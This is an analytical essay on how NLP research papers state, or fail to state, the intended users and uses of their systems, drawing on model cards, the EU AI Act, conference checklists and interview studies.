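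*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) measured how often Whisper invented text when transcribing interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. The rate for Nabla's adapted version of Whisper in medical consultations could be higher or lower.

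After the report, OpenAI said it was studying how to reduce fabrications and used researchers' feedback in its updates. Nabla acknowledged the problem and said it was working on it. The model card's caution gave reporters a published standard for judging the use, but it gave patients and hospitals no power over either company.

The card's wording was also part of the problem. It does not mention medicine, and a company could argue that a transcript is outside a "high-risk domain" as long as a doctor reviews the note. A warning such as "Do not use for medical records unless the clinician can check the recording" would have left much less room for argument, though it still would not have been binding.

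### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

A company's statement of purpose can have legal force. The European Union's AI Act defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the specific context and conditions of use. The *provider* is the person or organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The purpose is whatever the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. As with the British rules for medical software, a company therefore cannot rely on a cautious disclaimer if it advertises the system for other uses.

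A system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is *high-risk*, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Providers must also consider misuse they could reasonably foresee. If another organisation changes the purpose of a system already on the market so that it becomes high-risk, that organisation takes on the provider's duties.

Most research papers fall outside these rules. The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, although this does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A team that publishes a summariser for other researchers to study can normally rely on the first exemption, but a company that turns the summariser into a product cannot, even if it leaves the model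 unchanged.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025.

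The consultation team works in England, so the Act would apply only if a company offered the system in the EU or used its output there. A precise card would help that company by showing which uses the team has tested and where the company would need its own evidence.

### A card for the consultation system

Because the team has tested its system only with actors, its card has to separate what people can do with this version from what the team hopes doctors will do later. It also includes the tested domain and the known errors, which the standard card would place in other sections:

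> *Primary intended uses.* This version is for research on summarising medical consultations. It drafts a note from the transcript of an English-language consultation about one of ten common complaints. We hope a later version will save doctors time. A doctor would edit each draft and check medicines, doses and allergies against the transcript before saving the note. *Primary intended users.* We intend this version for researchers and the later one for family doctors in England whose practices choose to use it. *Tested domain.* We trained and tested the model on 600 consultations between family doctors and actors playing patients. Most speakers had southern English accents, and we typed the transcripts by hand. *Known errors.* Doctors found a serious error in 8 of 100 drafts. We do not know how many of these errors a doctor would catch while editing. *Out-of-scope uses.* This version should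 not be used for real patients' records, or to write letters to patients, suggest diagnoses or decide insurance claims. We have not tested it on transcripts from speech-recognition software, which can change or invent words, and the model cannot detect such errors.

The last entry is the most likely to matter in practice, since a developer who builds a product from this model will probably connect it to a speech recogniser such as Whisper. A symptom invented by the recogniser could then pass into a fluent draft, and a doctor who checked the draft against the transcript would find the same symptom there. The developer would therefore need to keep the recording, at least until the doctor has approved the note.

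## What conferences ask and how authors answer

The consultation team also has to follow the rules of the conference where it wants to publish. The main machine learning and NLP conferences expect authors to consider risks, limitations and data, but their standard questions do not directly cover who would use the work.

### Impact statements at machine learning conferences

In 2020, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine learning conference, began requiring a broader impact statement in every paper. Authors had to discuss "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and in theoretical work, authors could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos,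 2021) points out that the organisers sent mixed signals about how much the statement mattered. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement but reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds.

In 2021, after a year, the organisers replaced the requirement with a checklist that includes the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors can put the discussion anywhere in the paper. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021), the organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The new question covers only harms, so authors no longer have to explain who would benefit. The discussion counts towards the page limit, but authors received an extra page for this and other new requirements.

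The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also has an impact statement, but its paper template supplies a stock sentence for authors with nothing specific to discuss. Authors who use it state that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, none of which they feel they need to highlight. A paper that proves a mathematical bound omits little by using this sentence, but the consultation paper would fail to mention the patient whose allergy is missing from the draft.

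ICML sets a higher standard in its *Publication Ethics*, asking authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly tied to their method, application or data, and to explain their decisions.

### The Responsible NLP Checklist

The *Ethics FAQ* for ACL's 2021 conference advised authors to describe a dataset in enough detail for readers to understand "which speaker populations the technology could be expected to work for". Such a description helps a buyer judge whether a system suits a region or dialect, but the speakers in a dataset are often not the people who will use the system.

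ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the ACL's conferences, introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist at the end of 2021. Before that, it had pointed authors to separate checklists for ethics and reproducibility (*Arr Changes December*, 2021). The 2022 conference of the ACL's North American chapter (NAACL) made the checklist compulsory, according to its *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. That year, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) also began requiring a separate limitations section.

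The current checklist has five groups of questions, labelled A to E. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". After a "yes" they cite the section of the paper that contains the information, and after a "no" they give a reason or supply what is missing. ACL Rolling Review does not treat a "no" as grounds for rejection, but it rejects papers without review if their authors systematically fail to cite sections or give reasons.

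Three questions come closest to the use context:

| Question | Wording | Advice to authors |
|---|---|---|
| A2, risks | "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" | Consider misuse, errors, and whether some stakeholders gain while others lose |
| B3, intended use | Was your use of existing artefacts "consistent with their intended use"? "For the artifacts you create, do you specify intended use" and whether it fits the conditions under which you got the data? | Choose a compatible licence and specify where people can use the artefact safely |
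| B5, documentation | "Did you provide documentation of the artifacts", such as "coverage of domains, languages, and linguistic phenomena" or the demographic groups represented? | Name the language, even for a common benchmark, and describe the domain and the writers |

None of the three directly covers who the users are. The advice on A2 comes closest, since ACL Rolling Review suggests that authors consider different stakeholders and explain how they intend people to use their systems. But ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to have no particular application, and encourages discussing this only if authors see a path to one.

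"Intended use" in B3 largely means permitted use, so an answer need not name a user. The question's example is that data obtained for research should not be used for anything else. The consultation team could satisfy B3 by writing "for research only", which would address the licence terms without stating whether the system is for doctors or patients.

The team could answer "yes" to all three questions without revising its vague opening. It could cite a paragraph about omitted allergies for A2, the licence for B3, and a description of the accents in the recordings for B5. A reader would still not know whether anyone checks a draft before it enters the patient's record.

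### Answers at EMNLP 2025

Authors used to fill in the Responsible NLP Checklist mainly for reviewers. The ACL's 2023 conference published the completed checklists, and in June 2025 ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that EMNLP and later ACL conferences would publish them with every accepted paper. The organisers hoped authors would think harder about their answers if everyone could see them.

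In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Nusrath Jinnath and Wei Zhao of the University of Aberdeen analysed 3,214 completed forms containing 73,922 answers. The forms came from 1,809 papers in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, a companion publication for papers that reviewers consider sound but often narrower. A language model used the text of each form and an image of its tick boxes to convert it into data. Jinnath and Zhao compared 71 of the converted forms with the originals and found three errors in 2,911 items, so the conversion seems reliable.

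In the main track, 57.8% of the answers were "yes", 11.3% "no" and 30.9% "not applicable". Authors answered "yes" most often about limitations, artefacts and experiments, and much less often about risks and human annotators.

Jinnath and Zhao plot the answers to B3 in a chart but do not discuss its rate. They mention only that B4, on personal and offensive content, has the lowest rate of "yes" answers in its group, so the rate for B3 is higher. Even an exact rate would be hard to interpret, because the question has two parts. Authors who only reuse a public dataset can truthfully answer "yes" if they respected its terms, and authors who release a new system can answer "yes" if they specify its intended use. The answer alone does not distinguish these cases. Authors also often cite the same section for B3 as for B2, the question about licences, which is consistent with many of them treating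 intended use as a question of permission.

#### Reasons for answering "no"

Jinnath and Zhao found 2,074 "no" answers in the main track that needed a reason. Authors left the reason blank in 213 cases and wrote ten words or fewer in another 721. The paper reports the combined share as 44.9% and describes these responses as poor or in bad faith.

That description is too harsh for the short answers. ACL Rolling Review's example of an acceptable reason, that the authors could not find a dataset's licence, is only twelve words long. One of Jinnath and Zhao's own examples of an explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would count as brief. The 213 blank answers, about 10% of the total, are the more reliable sign of neglect.

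Authors most often omit the reason for a "no" answer on A2, the question about risks. They give no reason for 17.1% of the 223 "no" answers to this question, compared with 3.1% of the 324 "no" answers about the use of AI assistants.

#### What the 53% probably counts

Jinnath and Zhao claim that 53% of authors dismiss the potential risks or social impacts of their work. But 223 papers are only 12% of the main track, and they do not explain the difference.

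They most likely added the "not applicable" answers to the "no" answers. If so, about 41% of the papers, or roughly 736, would have "not applicable" as the answer to A2. Some of these may be questions that authors skipped, since the published forms mark those with a separate symbol but the analysis sorts every answer into "yes", "no" or "not applicable".

"Dismiss" is therefore too strong. Some authors may have dismissed the question, but others may have written theoretical papers with no application in mind. Similarly, a "no" to A2 means that the authors did not discuss risks. Jinnath and Zhao go too far when they read it as a claim that there are none. The figure supports the more modest conclusion that around half of the papers probably did not claim to discuss risks.

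#### Contradictory answers

Each group from B to E opens with a general question, such as whether the authors used or created any artefacts. If they answer "no", they should not then answer "yes" to a detailed question about those artefacts. In the abstract, Jinnath and Zhao report contradictions of this kind in 6% of all checklists, but in the body they report them in 281 main-track papers, or 15.5%. The higher figure is more credible because it matches their counts:

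| Group of questions | Main-track papers with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| B, artefacts | 171 (9.5%) |
| C, experiments | 50 (2.8%) |
| D, human annotators and participants | 77 (4.3%) |
| E, AI assistants | 12 (0.7%) |
| Any group | 281 (15.5%) |

The rows add up to more than 281 because some papers contradict themselves in several groups. The rate in Findings is 18.1%, so combining the two tracks does not produce 6% either.

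Most contradictions are in the group containing B3 and B5. Some authors may not have realised that "artifacts" includes datasets and code. Jinnath and Zhao propose that the form disable the detailed questions after an author answers "no" to the general question. This would remove the contradictions, but if the "no" was the mistake, it would also remove the correct detailed answers.

#### Whether a "yes" is true

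Jinnath and Zhao analyzed what authors ticked and left it to later work to check how often the cited sections answer the questions. They noticed that authors sometimes answer A2 by citing a limitations section that covers only technical matters.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) cites figures from the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2019 that suggest how far authors' answers can differ from what reviewers confirm. Authors reported that code was available for 38.8% of submissions, while at least one reviewer confirmed this for 27.7%. Authors and reviewers can disagree much more about whether a paragraph specifies an intended use than about whether a link to code works.

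### What authors write in ethics and impact statements

Written impact statements are better evidence of what authors consider than checklist ticks, because they contain more detail. Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers at NeurIPS 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of the papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers.

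The 35 NLP papers had unusually long statements, averaging 340 words. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper has a statement of 4,337 words, and without it the NLP average falls to 223.

Length does not show whether authors identified anyone. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore read a random sample of 300 of the statements and recorded what they covered:

| Content | Statements |
|---|---|
| Who might be affected | 193 (64.3%) |
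| Bias or fairness | 72 (24%) |
| Who should act to reduce harm | 72 (24%) |
| Privacy | 58 (19.3%) |
| Jobs and work | 19 (6.3%) |

The 64.3% figure is generous because it includes authors who named only a field, such as healthcare, as well as those who named a group, such as people with aphasia. An author who wrote that a summariser "could benefit healthcare" would count, although the beneficiaries could be doctors, patients, insurers or hospital managers. The category also mixes people who would use a system with people it might harm.

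The authors tended to emphasise benefits. Some listed only benefits, and others added a short caveat at the end, such as that any such method could have military uses. Ashurst and colleagues found the same tendency by counting words. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any of these words.

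Two studies examine ethics statements in NLP papers. Benotti and Blackburn (2022), in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, classified every such section at the ACL's 2021 conference by whether it covers benefits, potential harms and vulnerable groups. Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, extracted 1,580 statements of ethical concern from papers in the ACL Anthology and compared them with concerns that members of the public listed in a survey. Both studies help show which harms researchers think about. To learn about intended use, someone would have to reread the same texts and record who acts on the output.

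### Whether requirements change what authors report

A requirement can make authors write about a subject. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast their findings with a study of influential machine learning papers, which found that the papers hardly ever discussed benefits or harms to society. At NeurIPS 2020, which required a statement on these effects, 90% of papers at least attempted one, and even among theory papers 75% did. Most of these statements would probably not have been written without the requirement.

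Whether checklists improve reporting is less clear. Magnusson and colleagues studied an earlier ACL form, the NLP Reproducibility Checklist, which conferences introduced in 2020. They compared authors' answers with a hand check of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018. Authors reported eight of ten items more often after the checklist's introduction. But the later figures come from authors describing their own papers, so they may overstate the rise. The rates stayed almost the same across four conferences in 2020 and 2021.

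That checklist had one item about domain, which was whether the paper named the language. Among submissions with new data, 86.6% of authors claimed to have named it. Ducel and colleagues found the language named in only about 63% of the ACL papers they read, but many of those papers are much older, so the gap does not show how far authors overstate. A team could measure overstatement by checking whether the papers marked "yes" name the language.

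The best evidence about the current checklist comes from a neighbouring subject, human annotation. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set of 41 papers, the model agreed with the final human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other (alpha around 0.6). Each task received a score:

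> score = details reported ÷ details that apply to the task

For example, if ten details apply to a task and the paper reports six of them, the score is 0.6. A task with only one annotator does not lose points for omitting agreement between annotators.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues then extended the 2018–2021 trend in average scores and compared it with the actual scores after the checklist was introduced in 2022. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. Scores kept rising, but more slowly than before.

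This does not prove that the checklist failed. Four years is too short a period to project a trend reliably, and reporting could not have kept improving at the same rate forever. NeurIPS had introduced its own checklist in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. There is also no comparison group of similar papers whose authors never saw the form. Kunilovskaya and colleagues did show that a change in how papers use annotation cannot fully explain the slowdown. Authors report less about annotation when they use it to evaluate a model than when they use it to build a dataset, and evaluation became more common after 2022, but the scores levelled off for both purposes.

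The rates for individual details are also informative:

| Detail | Annotation tasks for which authors report it |
|---|---|
| How they recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Guidelines for annotators | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

These rates cover the whole period and come from papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, so they may be higher than in NLP generally. The checklist has separate questions on recruitment and instructions, yet authors report one nearly three times as often as the other, so including a question is evidently not enough to make a detail common. The checklist has no question on intended users, so there is little reason to expect that it has made authors name them more often.

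### A comparison with medicine

Medical researchers have a more direct rule. TRIPOD, the reporting guideline that model cards resemble, covers studies of models that predict whether a patient has or will develop a condition. Its 2024 version, TRIPOD+AI, includes an item under which authors should describe the model's intended purpose in a patient's care, the target population, and the intended users, such as health professionals, patients or the public. An NLP paper that met this item would contain most of a statement of intended use.

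However, medical authors often leave out information that such guidelines cover. Heus and colleagues (2018) reviewed 146 publications from just before the original version of TRIPOD appeared in 2015, and found that the median publication reported 44% of its items. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) found a median of about 39% in 152 studies of machine learning prediction models from 2018 and 2019. The reviews cover different kinds of models, so the lower figure does not mean that reporting got worse, but together they show no sign of a large improvement.

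Neither figure shows how often authors name intended users, because the original version had no separate item for them. The comparison supports adding a direct question to the ACL's checklist, mainly because authors and reviewers would then know what to look for. It gives no reason to expect that most authors would answer the question fully.

### Checking an answer as a reviewer

Reviewers can look for the missing information without waiting for a new form. Suppose the consultation team answers B3 with "Yes, Section 1". The reviewer opens Section 1 and looks for a named user, an action and a setting. These are three possible versions of that section:

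| What Section 1 contains | User | Action | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We address the burden of documentation with a model that summarises consultations" | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| "Our system helps doctors save time" | Doctors | Missing | Missing |
| "Family doctors edit the draft before saving it to the patient's record in their practice" | Family doctors | Edit and save the draft | Family practice |

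The second version is the easiest to accept without scrutiny because it mentions a user and a benefit, but it doesn't specify whether the doctor reads the draft.

If something is missing, the reviewer should specify what it is:

> Your answer to B3 cites Section 1, where I found what the system does but not who uses the summary, what they do with it, or where. If a doctor edits the summary, could you explain that? If the model is only for research, could you say so and list clinical use as out of scope?

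This is more helpful than "Please discuss the broader impact", which the authors could satisfy with another sentence about the burden on health services.

The same method works for A2, except that the reviewer looks for a group of people and something that could happen to them. Many answers contain little detail. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for their paper on detecting promotional language in biomedical research, Batalo, Shimomoto and colleagues (2026) answer A2 with only "yes" and "Limitations". That follows the instructions, since authors only have to cite a section. The section may well cover risks, but the reviewer has to read it to find out. In the consultation paper, a limitations section would answer A2 if it explained what happens to a patient when a draft omits an allergy, but not if it mentioned only the small number of recordings.

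For B5, the reviewer compares the domain in the cited section with the one in the title and abstract. If the section describes consultations with actors in England but the abstract describes a system for "clinical conversations", the authors need to narrow the claim or test the system more widely.

A "no" can be more informative than a "yes". If the team wrote "No, we have not decided whether the summaries are for doctors or patients, so we release the model for research only", the reviewer would know what is missing. ACL Rolling Review instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and penalising such an answer would encourage authors to tick "yes" even when it is untrue.

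An answer of "not applicable" needs a quick check against the paper's introduction. It is a reasonable answer to A2 for a study of grammar, unless the authors also claim that their findings will improve medical care. It should rarely be the answer to B3, because nearly all NLP papers use or create an artefact.

Software can do part of this work. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) tested a language model that compared NeurIPS authors' checklist answers with their papers and suggested improvements before submission. Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2025) present a similar tool for the ACL's checklist in *ConfReady*. Such tools can find a cited section faster than a reviewer can. But the current guidance on B3 doesn't include looking for a user, so a tool that follows it could approve "for research only", as a hurried reviewer might. To make the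 tool check for a user, an action and a setting, someone has to add those items to its instructions.

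## Why papers leave it out

Schlichtkrull and colleagues found vague framings in 56 of 100 fact-checking papers and offered four guesses about the cause. They added that a proper answer would require interviewing the authors. The closest evidence comes from studies in which other researchers explained related habits, such as how they test their systems and whether they try to foresee harm.

Interviews matter because very different causes can leave the same gap in a paper. Suppose someone asks the consultation team why its original opening did not mention who would read the summaries:

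| The team's answer | Explanation |
|---|---|
| "The doctor, obviously." | The benefit seems too obvious to explain |
| "Our patients were actors, so we avoided promises about real ones." | The data are artificial |
| "We needed a better ROUGE score to get published." | The field rewards scores |
| "We don't know enough about how doctors work." | The relevant knowledge belongs to another field |
| "Anyone with a conversation to summarise." | The authors want a general-purpose system |
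| "Nobody. It's only a prototype." | The authors are far from any deployment |
| "The hospital can decide that." | Use is someone else's responsibility |
| "Reviewers would have called it too narrow." | A precise statement seems risky |

A team that answers "The doctor, obviously" has chosen a user and only needs a reminder to write it down. A team that answers "Nobody" has not chosen one, and a reminder might just prompt it to invent one. (If the team had wanted only to learn something about language, it would not need a user at all.)

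### The four guesses about fact-checking

Some fact-checking datasets, such as FEVER, contain claims written for the dataset, and others provide no evidence for or against each claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that such data make it hard for authors to claim that a system works on real misinformation. If this were the main cause of vagueness, papers with real data should be clearer. But one of the vague papers they quote introduces LIAR, a collection of 12,836 real statements labelled with speaker, party and truthfulness. The explanation fits hate-speech papers even less well, since they mostly use real posts, yet vague identification is more than twice as common in them as in fact-checking papers. Authors with artificial data may be reluctant to promise results, but they can still name the people they hope to help.

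Another guess is that competing on a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their scores on a shared test, is easier than involving users. In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence for this. They interviewed 18 people who work on text-generation systems, then surveyed 61. In the survey, 85% said they often or always used automatic metrics, while 30% evaluated their systems with users in real deployments. 55% ranked existing standards and practices among the top three considerations guiding their evaluations.

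Leaderboards explain why papers lack user studies better than they explain why papers don't name intended users, since naming doctors as the users takes one sentence and no experiment. The two omissions could still be connected, because a team that isn't designing a test with doctors has no need to decide which doctors it means.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also suspect that the benefit of a technique seems self-evident to researchers heavily invested in it. Do, Pang and colleagues heard some similar remarks when they interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities about the unintended consequences of their work (*That's important, but*, 2023). One professor of NLP explained that her research was meant to reduce an existing problem, so "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar cause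 of unforeseen consequences in 1936. People who feel that their values require an action may not consider what else will follow from it.

However, the professor was explaining why she did not look for harm, which is different from leaving users out of a paper. Obviousness also cannot explain every case, because one of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees usually tried not to think about users and so had no obvious user to leave out.

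The last guess is that NLP researchers find the relevant work in psychology and journalism daunting or hard to access. Several of Do and colleagues' interviewees did feel unprepared to think about their work's effects on society. One new faculty member felt responsible but "incredibly ill-equipped", and another had time to ask outsiders for quick "sanity checks" but not to bring them into a project. None of the 20 interviewees reported using existing brainstorming tools.

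Unfamiliarity with the users' profession probably explains why papers leave out evidence better than it explains why they leave out users. Without reading any medical research, the consultation team can write that doctors edit the drafts, but it needs such research to argue that editing catches enough errors. If unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, teams that include someone from the users' profession should write clearer statements. The fact-checking paper from Full Fact fits this prediction, but it is a single case, and critics picked it as an example because it was clear.

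### The ambition to be general-purpose

Authors who want their system to work for everyone may see no reason to name anyone. In the summarisation papers that Liu and colleagues coded, vagueness about users and about domain do go together. Of the 18 papers that mention users only vaguely, 12 have the "general" domain label, compared with about 8% of the 56 that describe their users. The review's totals also give a rough figure for the papers that never mention users:

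| How the authors treat users | Papers | Share with the "general" label |
|---|---|---|
| Describe them | 56 | About 8% |
| Mention them vaguely | 18 | 67% |
| Do not mention them | 259 | About 60% |

(The last figure comes from subtracting the first two groups from the 173 "general" papers.)

The gap is far too large to be chance, but it does not show that general ambitions cause authors to leave out users. Part of the gap comes from the coding, since the "general" label includes papers that don't mention a domain. A paper with a short introduction and no details about use will therefore appear both vague about users and general in domain, even if its author never meant to build a general system.

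The cause could also run in the opposite direction. A team that has never chosen a user has no reason to prefer medical conversations to news, so it may build a "general" system by default. Or something else could cause both gaps. A team that downloads a standard news dataset to compete on a leaderboard can finish its paper without choosing a user or a domain.

Coders could make some progress by separating explicit claims of generality from mere failure to name a domain. If ambition matters, authors who claim that their system suits any text should still omit users more often than authors who name a domain. This separation would remove the overlap in the coding, but someone would still have to ask the authors which decision came first.

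*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees believed that the closer they were to a specific use, the more control they had over the effects of their work. One academic had developed a new way to optimise models and described its possible applications as "potentially endless". When asked about worrying uses, he could think only of the ways people can abuse machine learning in general.

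This supports the idea that a long list of possible uses makes each one seem less worth describing. But authors with a general aim can still give an example. A team that builds a summariser for any conversation could write that it tested the system with family doctors in mind.

### What the field rewards

Researchers have to persuade reviewers, who may care more about other things than about users. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They recorded which qualities the authors presented as desirable:

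| Quality | Papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96 |
| Generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89 |
| Building on past work | 88 |
| Quantitative evidence | 85 |
| Efficiency | 84 |
| Novelty | 77 |

They also checked whether each paper connected its work to a need in society. Sixty-eight papers did not mention a need, 17 mentioned one without justifying the connection, 11 justified it somewhat, and four justified it rigorously. So about half of the 32 papers that mention a need don't explain how the work would help, which resembles the vague framings in NLP.

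These are all machine learning papers published before NeurIPS required impact statements. They show what influential papers emphasise, but not that describing a use makes a paper less likely to be published or cited, because Birhane and colleagues did not compare them with rejected or rarely cited papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers more of computer science, but leaves the relationship between values and citations to future work.

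*A Major Obstacle for NLP Research* (Kann, Dudy and McCarthy, 2022) argues that pressure to publish pushes researchers towards questions they can answer quickly. In 2021, 14 people each published at least five first-author papers at the leading NLP conferences. The most productive published 16 across all venues. If each paper takes a week to write, that person spent nearly a third of the year writing.

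Kann and colleagues also examined 30 random papers from sessions on translation, dialogue, question answering and summarisation at EMNLP 2021. Three teams had involved users, all during evaluation. Two others had based their research question on users' needs, and the remaining 25 had done neither.

This count shows how rarely researchers involve users, but not that they lack the time. Time pressure better explains why researchers skip a study than why they leave a sentence out of a paper. The consultation team might need weeks to interview doctors, but naming them in the paper would take a minute.

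All 20 researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues thought it was important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Half said they did not spend enough time on it, and another four said they spent none. They mostly did so when a grant application, ethics review or conference required it. They blamed this on the lack of a clear method and the pressure to publish quickly.

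Researchers may prefer to blame the system for their own omissions, so these accounts need other support. Zhou and colleagues found that 77% of their survey participants, including 90% of the academics, evaluated systems partly to report results in a paper. One interviewee complained that reviewers cared only about the number of benchmarks. An academic told Widder and Nafus much the same about conferences: "Usually they just want to see your result."

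#### An example from language documentation

Linguists who document languages with few remaining speakers spend much of their time *glossing*, or labelling each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical function. NLP researchers have built systems to help. According to *GlossAssist* (2026), these systems have become more accurate on benchmarks, but adoption has lagged for structural reasons.

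*Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* (2025) attributes the problem partly to narrow research aims. Researchers often work on *shared tasks*, competitions in which every team receives the same data and simplified problem. The simplification makes the work manageable, but a team can win without learning what a linguist needs. Gessler (2022) gives a more mundane explanation, which is that many NLP tools do not work well with the software linguists already use.

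The example supports the claim that benchmarks can draw attention away from users. It is weaker evidence about papers that don't state their intended use, because everyone in this field knows that the intended users are linguists. Naming them has evidently not been enough to produce tools that they adopt.

### Distance from deployment

A university team may never expect anyone to use its system. Zhou and colleagues' survey allows a comparison between 31 academics and 30 other participants, most of whom worked in industry or in both industry and academia:

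| | Academics | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Had no plans to deploy the system | 39% | 13% |
| Often or always evaluated with users in a real deployment | 12% | 46% |
| Ranked performance in deployment among their top three considerations | 12% | 46% |

The interviewee who tried not to think about users also said that nobody had ever deployed the models and that probably nobody would. This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns users and not just harm. But Zhou and colleagues recruited a small sample through contacts and social media, and they did not check whether the academics' papers were vaguer.

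Academics co-wrote about 90% of the papers in the summarisation review, a third of those with industry co-authors. Liu and colleagues suspect that the small number of papers from outside universities makes it harder for the field to consider real-world effects. If they are right, papers with industry authors should name users more often than other papers, at least when they cover the same tasks. Someone could check this with existing data.

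Deployment experience alone does not seem to solve the problem. All of Do and colleagues' interviewees had some industry experience, nine had released a public product, and 18 had seen their work have unintended consequences. They still did not look for such consequences in advance. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 43% of non-academics agreed that fairness and inclusion matter less for academic prototypes, compared with 26% of academics, so people closer to deployment were apparently more willing to excuse research further from it.

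Researchers can also misjudge how far their work is from public use. An NLP student told Do and colleagues about a prototype that her team put online, expecting few people to try it. Members of the public entered more than a million examples designed to make it fail. The team spent nights fixing the system and eventually published a disclaimer.

### Use as someone else's responsibility

Most of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed accepted that AI systems can cause harm, but considered preventing it someone else's job. Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with *modularity*, the practice of building software from separate parts so that each developer can ignore the details of the other parts. Developers may come to think they can also ignore the people who use their part.

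For example, one engineer combined existing components into a machine translation demo and released it for others to build on. He did not consider it his job to deal with biased translations. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Another developer compared himself to someone who makes machines for producing pipes. He did not know how he could stop the harm if a buyer used such a machine to make gun barrels, because he had not made the gun.

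We would expect vague identification from researchers who think this way, because they build the part that detects false claims and leave somebody else to decide what happens next. But Widder and Nafus did not examine research papers, and only four of their interviewees were university researchers. They also asked about harm, while many researchers who write vague papers readily take credit for a benefit. Believing that use is someone else's business should make researchers cautious about promising to fight misinformation, but it clearly does not.

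Other studies found similar attitudes. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 36% agreed that fairness and inclusion are a separate research area from evaluating generated text. Some of Do and colleagues' interviewees relied on their university's ethics board to notice possible harm to society, although American rules direct these boards to consider a study's participants and exclude wider effects. Ruster's literature review in *Responsible AI Practices* lists modularity among four common barriers, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats Widder and Nafus's conclusion. These two works show that the explanation has become popular but add no new evidence for it.

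The attitude can also change. Several of Widder and Nafus's interviewees felt more responsible when a friend asked about their job or when their own reputation was at risk. One wanted his employer to tell him where people used his software and for what purpose, so he may have ignored its uses mainly because nobody had told him about them.

### The same authors in different venues

If a field's habits influence what researchers report, the same researchers should write differently for different readers. While preparing their review, Liu and colleagues read eight summarisation papers from different venues. Those from human-computer interaction and social computing focused more on stakeholders and how people use a system. Eight papers are too few to establish a pattern, especially since their topics differed.

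*Good Intentions Beyond ACL* (LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger comparison, using 309,208 papers on NLP and closely related subjects. It classifies a paper as "social good" if it addresses one of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as health, education or peace. A paper counts as the work of ACL authors if at least one author had published three or more papers at ACL venues.

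Papers by ACL authors were about three times as likely to address social good when they appeared outside the ACL's archive. But at other computer science venues, only 10% of ACL authors' papers did, which is similar to the rate at ACL venues. Across all authors, 55% of papers in the social sciences and 52% in health and medicine addressed social good. Any difference in norms therefore seems to be between computer science and other disciplines rather than specific to the ACL.

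The study cannot show that venues cause the difference. A team that works with a hospital may choose both a medical topic and a medical journal. Or it may send its paper to a journal after an ACL conference has rejected it, as LeFevre and colleagues point out. The groups may also contain different people. A paper by nine doctors and one experienced NLP researcher counts as the work of ACL authors, even if the doctors decided what it was about.

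The study also doesn't measure whether papers named a user. A paper that promises to "fight hate" without further explanation could count as work for peace. The automatic classifier agreed with human judgement on 77.5% of a sample of 200 papers, which is accurate enough to detect a threefold difference but not small ones. A better test would compare how the same first author describes similar systems in an NLP paper and in a medical journal.

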